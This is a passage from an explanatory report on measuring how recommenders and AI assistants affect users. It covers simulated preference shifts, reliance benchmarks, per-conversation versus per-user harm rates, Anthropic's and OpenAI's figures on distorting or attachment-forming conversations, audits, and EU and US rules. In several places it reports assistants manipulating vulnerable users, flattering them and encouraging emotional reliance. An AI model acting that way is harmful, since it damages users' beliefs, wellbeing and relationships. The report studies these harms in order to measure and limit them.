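where a higher β makes her choices more predictable. If β is 1 and two items are worth 3 and 1 to her, she picks the better one about 88% of the time. A neural network then learns which preferences, changing over time, would best explain the choices in the records.

To test a new recommender, the method uses this network to simulate people. It estimates a person's current preferences, has the new recommender offer her some items and draws her choice at random according to the formula. It then adds that choice to her history and estimates her preferences again. Repeating this many times shows how her tastes would probably change.

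The next step is to compare the predicted change with a "safe" one, meaning a change that the designer has little reason to worry about. Carroll and colleagues use two versions. In one, the person's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if she saw random items. The distance from a safe change is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item she chooses under the new recommender and E means the average over many simulations. D is large if she values her choices much more than she would have done without the recommender's influence.

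Suppose a viewer initially values a cookery clip at 3 and an outraged political clip at 1. The model predicts that a new recommender would raise the political clip's value to 5, while random items would raise it only to 1.5. A recommender that maximises engagement will change her tastes, since 5 is more than 3. The penalised version adds up the item's value under her new preferences, her original ones and those she would have had with random items. The political clip scores 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5. If the cookery clip is worth 3 in all three cases, it scores 9, so the penalised recommender does not change her tastes.

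In the experiment, the network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The researchers then used the network to train one recommender to maximise long-term engagement and another with the penalty. The table shows the value of what users chose, calculated with their true preferences, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation's rules.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement | Trained with the penalty |
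|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those they started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 14%, and users' choices still had value by their original standards. When the researchers relied on the network's estimates of preferences, as a real company would have to, the engagement-trained recommender looked much safer than it was. Its three scores added up to an estimated 7.17, compared with a true total of 3.36. The network still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

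The test was favourable because the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards tastes that made them more predictable. Real people's tastes also depend on things outside the app, such as their friends and the news. A company's records might contain no examples of the change that a new recommender would cause. Random items are a doubtful stand-in for life without the app, and the penalty, like Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence, applies to good and bad changes alike. The preferences in the model also don't include friendships or skills.

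A company could check part of the method by predicting what people will choose under a new recommender, giving the recommender to a small random group, and comparing their choices with the predictions. The Netflix researchers checked their model of viewing in a similar way. But predicting what people will watch next month is easier than predicting whether their tastes will change, and nobody can observe tastes directly.

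### What a published score needs to include

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card. If a developer reports that the share of answers encouraging emotional reliance fell from 6% to 3%, the model may have improved, but the developer may also have changed the judge or used easier messages. Changing only the judge moved DarkBench's average for retention from 49% to 77%.

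For a reliance score to be useful, the developer should define reliance and give examples of answers that pass and fail. It should also say who or what judged the answers, report how closely those judgements match people's for that behaviour, and run the old and new models on the same messages. Results for the model with the product's own instructions and memory matter more than results for the model alone. Some test messages should be kept from the developer so that it can't train the model to pass them. Some should also come from vulnerable users, because standard tests often missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' models had learned.

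### Whether the scores predict effects on people

DarkBench, INTIMA and PersonaChatBench all score text. None of them followed users to find out whether those who used the worse-scoring models became more dependent. A company can therefore use the scores to notice that a new model behaves differently from the last one, but not to estimate how many users it will harm.

The human trials described earlier suggest that how well a conduct test predicts a model's effects on users will depend on which effect is measured. Kirk and colleagues' warmer models increased attachment but did not worsen emotional health over the month, so a conduct test that predicted both would have been right only about attachment. A higher score might not mean a larger effect either, since attachment in that trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

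Testing directly whether pre-release scores predict dependence in users would take many models as well as many people. Suppose researchers randomly assigned 4,000 people to ten assistants for three months and found a correlation of 0.6 between the assistants' retention scores and their users' loss of contact with friends. With only ten assistants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the result would be compatible with no link. Adding more people per assistant wouldn't solve this. A cheaper study could vary a single behaviour in one model, such as how it responds to a goodbye, over several levels. Researchers could then check whether the levels that score worse before release also lead people to use the assistant more than they had planned.

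## How should safety be measured in use, and who should do it?

Once an assistant is in use, its deployer can look for harm in real conversations instead of test messages. The deployer can run an automatic classifier over a sample of conversations and calculate the share it flags. This share can fall while users come to more harm, because the product also affects how many conversations people have.

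Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 conversations with an assistant in a month, and the classifier flags 10 of the 10,000. The rate is 1 per thousand. A year later the same people have 30 conversations each, and the classifier flags 24 of the 30,000. The rate has dropped to 0.8 per thousand, which the deployer could report as a 20% improvement. But the average user now has 2.4 times as many flagged conversations as before, since

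flagged conversations per user = rate per conversation × conversations per user.

Use has tripled, so the rate would have to fall below 0.33 per thousand before users had fewer flagged conversations than they started with.

The rate of harm per conversation is useful for judging whether the model handles a typical conversation better. It is a poor measure of harm from a product that raises demand for itself, because every harmless conversation the product adds lowers the rate. If users make a habit of chatting to the assistant over breakfast, the rate falls even if the model treats people in a crisis the same way as before. Recommenders have the same problem when their deployers count harmful videos per thousand views.

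### Severe cases among Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, whose results on thumbs-up ratings were discussed earlier, also estimated how common harmful patterns are in conversations with Claude. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

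| What the conversation contained | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken a distorted action | 0.018% |

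Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. They also calculate that, at Claude's rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. They expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

These figures don't show how many people are affected. Someone who has 10 conversations a week has 520 a year. If each one carried the same independent risk of 0.076%, the chance of at least one severe conversation in a year would be

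1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the severe conversations were concentrated instead, with 50 for each person affected, fewer than 1% of such users would have one. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so their data fit both possibilities. Some concentration is likely, because the risk depends heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

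The overall rate of flagged conversations depends on the mix of subjects. Suppose the classifier flags 8% of an assistant's 10,000 conversations about relationships and 0.5% of its 40,000 conversations about software. The overall rate is 2%. If the number of software conversations doubles, the rate falls to 1.3%, although people who ask about their relationships are no safer.

### A rise through 2025

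Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also became more common in the summer, then less common towards the end of the year.

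Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations. High-risk subjects became more popular, but rates also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects can't explain the whole increase. Rates rose sharply around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released, but the rise took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may also have become more willing to tell an assistant about their troubles, in which case the classifier was finding problems they already had.

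The people who give feedback may have changed too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about faulty code and 50, or 5%, are potentially distorting. If a better model halves the complaints about code, users rate only 750 conversations, and the potentially distorting share rises to 6.7% even though there are still 50 of them.

The researchers could not separate these causes and suspect several contributed. The trend is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

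### Following people from their first month

A deployer can avoid many of these problems by following a cohort, meaning everyone who started using the product in a given month, including those who later leave. The table shows an invented cohort of 1,000 people.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still active | 1,000 | 700 | 500 |
| Conversations per active user | 10 | 20 | 30 |
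| Flagged conversations that month | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Flagged per 1,000 active users | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| People with at least one flagged conversation so far | 8 | 45 | 80 |

The rate per conversation improves all year, while the people who stay have more and more flagged conversations. By the end, 8% of those who started have had at least one. This cumulative share cannot fall, so the deployer should compare it with the share for an earlier cohort after the same number of months. The deployer should also publish how the flagged conversations are distributed across people. The 80 people could have had one or two each, or 75 could have had one each and the other five a dozen each. Those five may need help that the rest don't.

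Averages also hide results for the heaviest users, who fared worst in the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier. Evaluators can use heavy use to decide which users to examine more closely, whether or not it caused the worse outcomes.

A deployer that reports on heavy users separately has to say how many there are, as well as what share of them show signs of reliance. Suppose 100 people use an assistant for more than ten hours a week and 20 of them show signs of reliance. A year later, 300 people use it that much and 45 show signs of reliance. The share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but only because the product has drawn many more people into heavy use, and the number showing signs of reliance has more than doubled.

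A cohort can't show on its own that the product caused the harm. People may disclose more as they get used to an assistant, or go through a divorce that would have happened anyway. The deployer needs a randomised comparison, such as a holdout group, to separate the product's effect from other causes.

### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

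A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. Over a year, it could mean anything from 0.15% of users, if the same people show signs every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. The figure also falls when unaffected users join. If ChatGPT gained 200 million casual users, none of them attached to it, the share would drop to 0.12% without any improvement for the 1.2 million.

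OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. In a test of difficult conversations, the share of responses that met the standards rose from 50% to 97%. These results are encouraging, but they only cover how the model responds to people who already seem reliant, and the number of reliant people could grow while the responses improve.

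Rare problems are especially hard to count. OpenAI explains that a classifier has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are reliant, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags about 2,350 people, of whom about 1,000 are false alarms. If the company halves the false alarms, the published figure drops by about a fifth, even though the number of reliant users is the same. Clinicians also disagree about cases. Those who assessed ChatGPT's responses on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

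OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with those it has already published because its methods will develop. A company can improve its definitions and still track the trend if it sets them before each release and, whenever it changes them, applies the old and new versions to the same month of conversations. It would then know how much of any change in the figures came from the new definitions.

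The figures from OpenAI and from Sharma and colleagues can't be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude, because OpenAI counts people and messages in a week, Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and they define the problem differently. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants. But the instructions are designed for single conversations, so they would miss problems that build up over many. OpenAI describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

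### When the deployer measures itself

A deployer usually controls the product, the sample and the metric, so it can produce a reassuring result without stating anything false. OpenAI published both of its figures on attachment, but a company that published only the share of messages would have reported an accurate number five times smaller than the other. Even without intending to mislead anyone, a team that can choose between five reasonable definitions is more likely to choose the most flattering one if its managers hope for good news.

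A company can also leave a risk unstudied. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT. Publishing results can also bring bad press. OpenAI's published percentages led to headlines about a million people in difficulty, while rivals that published nothing attracted no such attention.

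Deployers have the complete records and can run randomised tests on millions of people. Much of the best evidence on lasting effects, such as Google's work on ads, came from companies studying their own products. Excluding deployers from the measurement would do more harm than good. It is better to let them measure, but have someone else choose the main metrics in advance and check the results.

### What outsiders can check

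An auditor with access to a company's systems can draw its own random sample, so the company doesn't control who gets counted. Even if only 0.15% of users are reliant, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 150 of them, enough to estimate the share at between roughly 0.13% and 0.17%, leaving aside classifier errors. An auditor can also find out whether the company dropped a measure after seeing the results. But auditors paid by the company may be reluctant to risk losing the work, and an audit that checks only whether a company followed its own procedures won't show whether those procedures protect anyone.

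Independent researchers with access to data can ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor thought of, and can compare several products using one definition, but they depend on the company to provide complete records. Public data is of limited use because a list of the videos on a platform doesn't show which ones a particular teenager saw, and conversations with assistants are private.

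Researchers can set up an independent panel by recruiting users directly and recording their use with their consent, as Allcott and colleagues did with an app on people's phones. They can follow people after they leave a product, see when they switch to a rival, and ask about friends, sleep and skills, none of which appear in the deployer's logs. The main weakness of a panel is its small size. OpenAI's figure implies that a panel of 2,000 ChatGPT users would include about three people with signs of attachment, and that finding 100 would take about 67,000 members. People with something to hide may also decline to join.

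| Who measures | What they can verify | What they can't verify alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether the sample, definitions and published figures are sound | What happens to users outside the product |
| Researchers with company data | Whether the result holds under other definitions and on other products | Whether the company left anything out |
| Independent panel | Changes in people's lives, including after they leave | How common a rare harm is |

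The three work best together. For example, panel members could let an auditor match their records with the company's to check whether the company's classifier misses people whose friendships are declining.

### European action on addictive design

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Regulators can therefore challenge a company's measurements as well as its product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did both in its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also said that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how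 often people open it.

These indicators are better than total use, but they need interpreting. Someone may open an app twenty times a day because friends send her messages. A rise in night-time use among children is harder to explain as a benefit. The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo (*EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*) that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them.

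The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in July. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments but had proposed nothing satisfactory, according to Eunews (2026).

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued another preliminary finding, on how TikTok's main feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about, for example, sadness or body image. According to *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a report from Czech public television's ČT24, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. The Commission thinks pressing "not interested" may not change the feed because the algorithm prioritizes watch time. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says users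 have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

An outsider could settle part of this dispute only with records of individual feeds. Suppose one view in a thousand is of a video about extreme dieting. The platform's overall rate would be the same whether every user saw one such video in a thousand or these videos filled half the feeds of 0.2% of users and the rest saw none. ČT24 reports that in October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings about researchers' access to TikTok's public data. None of the preliminary findings decides a case, but if the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

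### American rules on companion chatbots

In the United States, most of the new rules on assistants come from the states and focus on children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, with three laws in force and nine taking effect in 2027. The laws mainly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, to protect minors and to respond properly to users in crisis.

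Colorado's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require platforms to report how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harming behaviour, according to EIN Presswire's *JOINT RELEASE* from the state's legislators. The count alone would be easy to misread because it rises when a company gains users or improves its detection, so the most careful company could report the highest count.

California requires the most measurement. Starting in July 2027, its new law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companion chatbot operators that admit children to assess the risks to those children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must describe how they tested for each kind of harm and, if they relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. Operators must also undergo independent audits, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

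The audits examine whether an operator has suitable policies and follows them, so a company could pass while more of its young users became dependent. The risk assessment covers psychological harm only if it is severe, and a slow loss of friends might not qualify. Other parts of the law do address dependence. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support or suggesting that children need to return often. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use any one operator's companion chatbots for at most two hours a day.

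Outsiders will see little of the audit results. The state's attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause, but must keep it confidential. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft mentioned a process for qualified researchers and state standards for auditors' independence, but the official digest of the final law mentions neither.

New York passed a broader law in October 2026. From January it will prohibit companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children, including flattery and claims to have emotions. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticised the law's "vague language". In the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, asks where ordinary responsiveness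 ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Enforcement will depend on people agreeing where that line falls in particular conversations, and in the tests described earlier, judges often disagreed about what counts as sycophancy.
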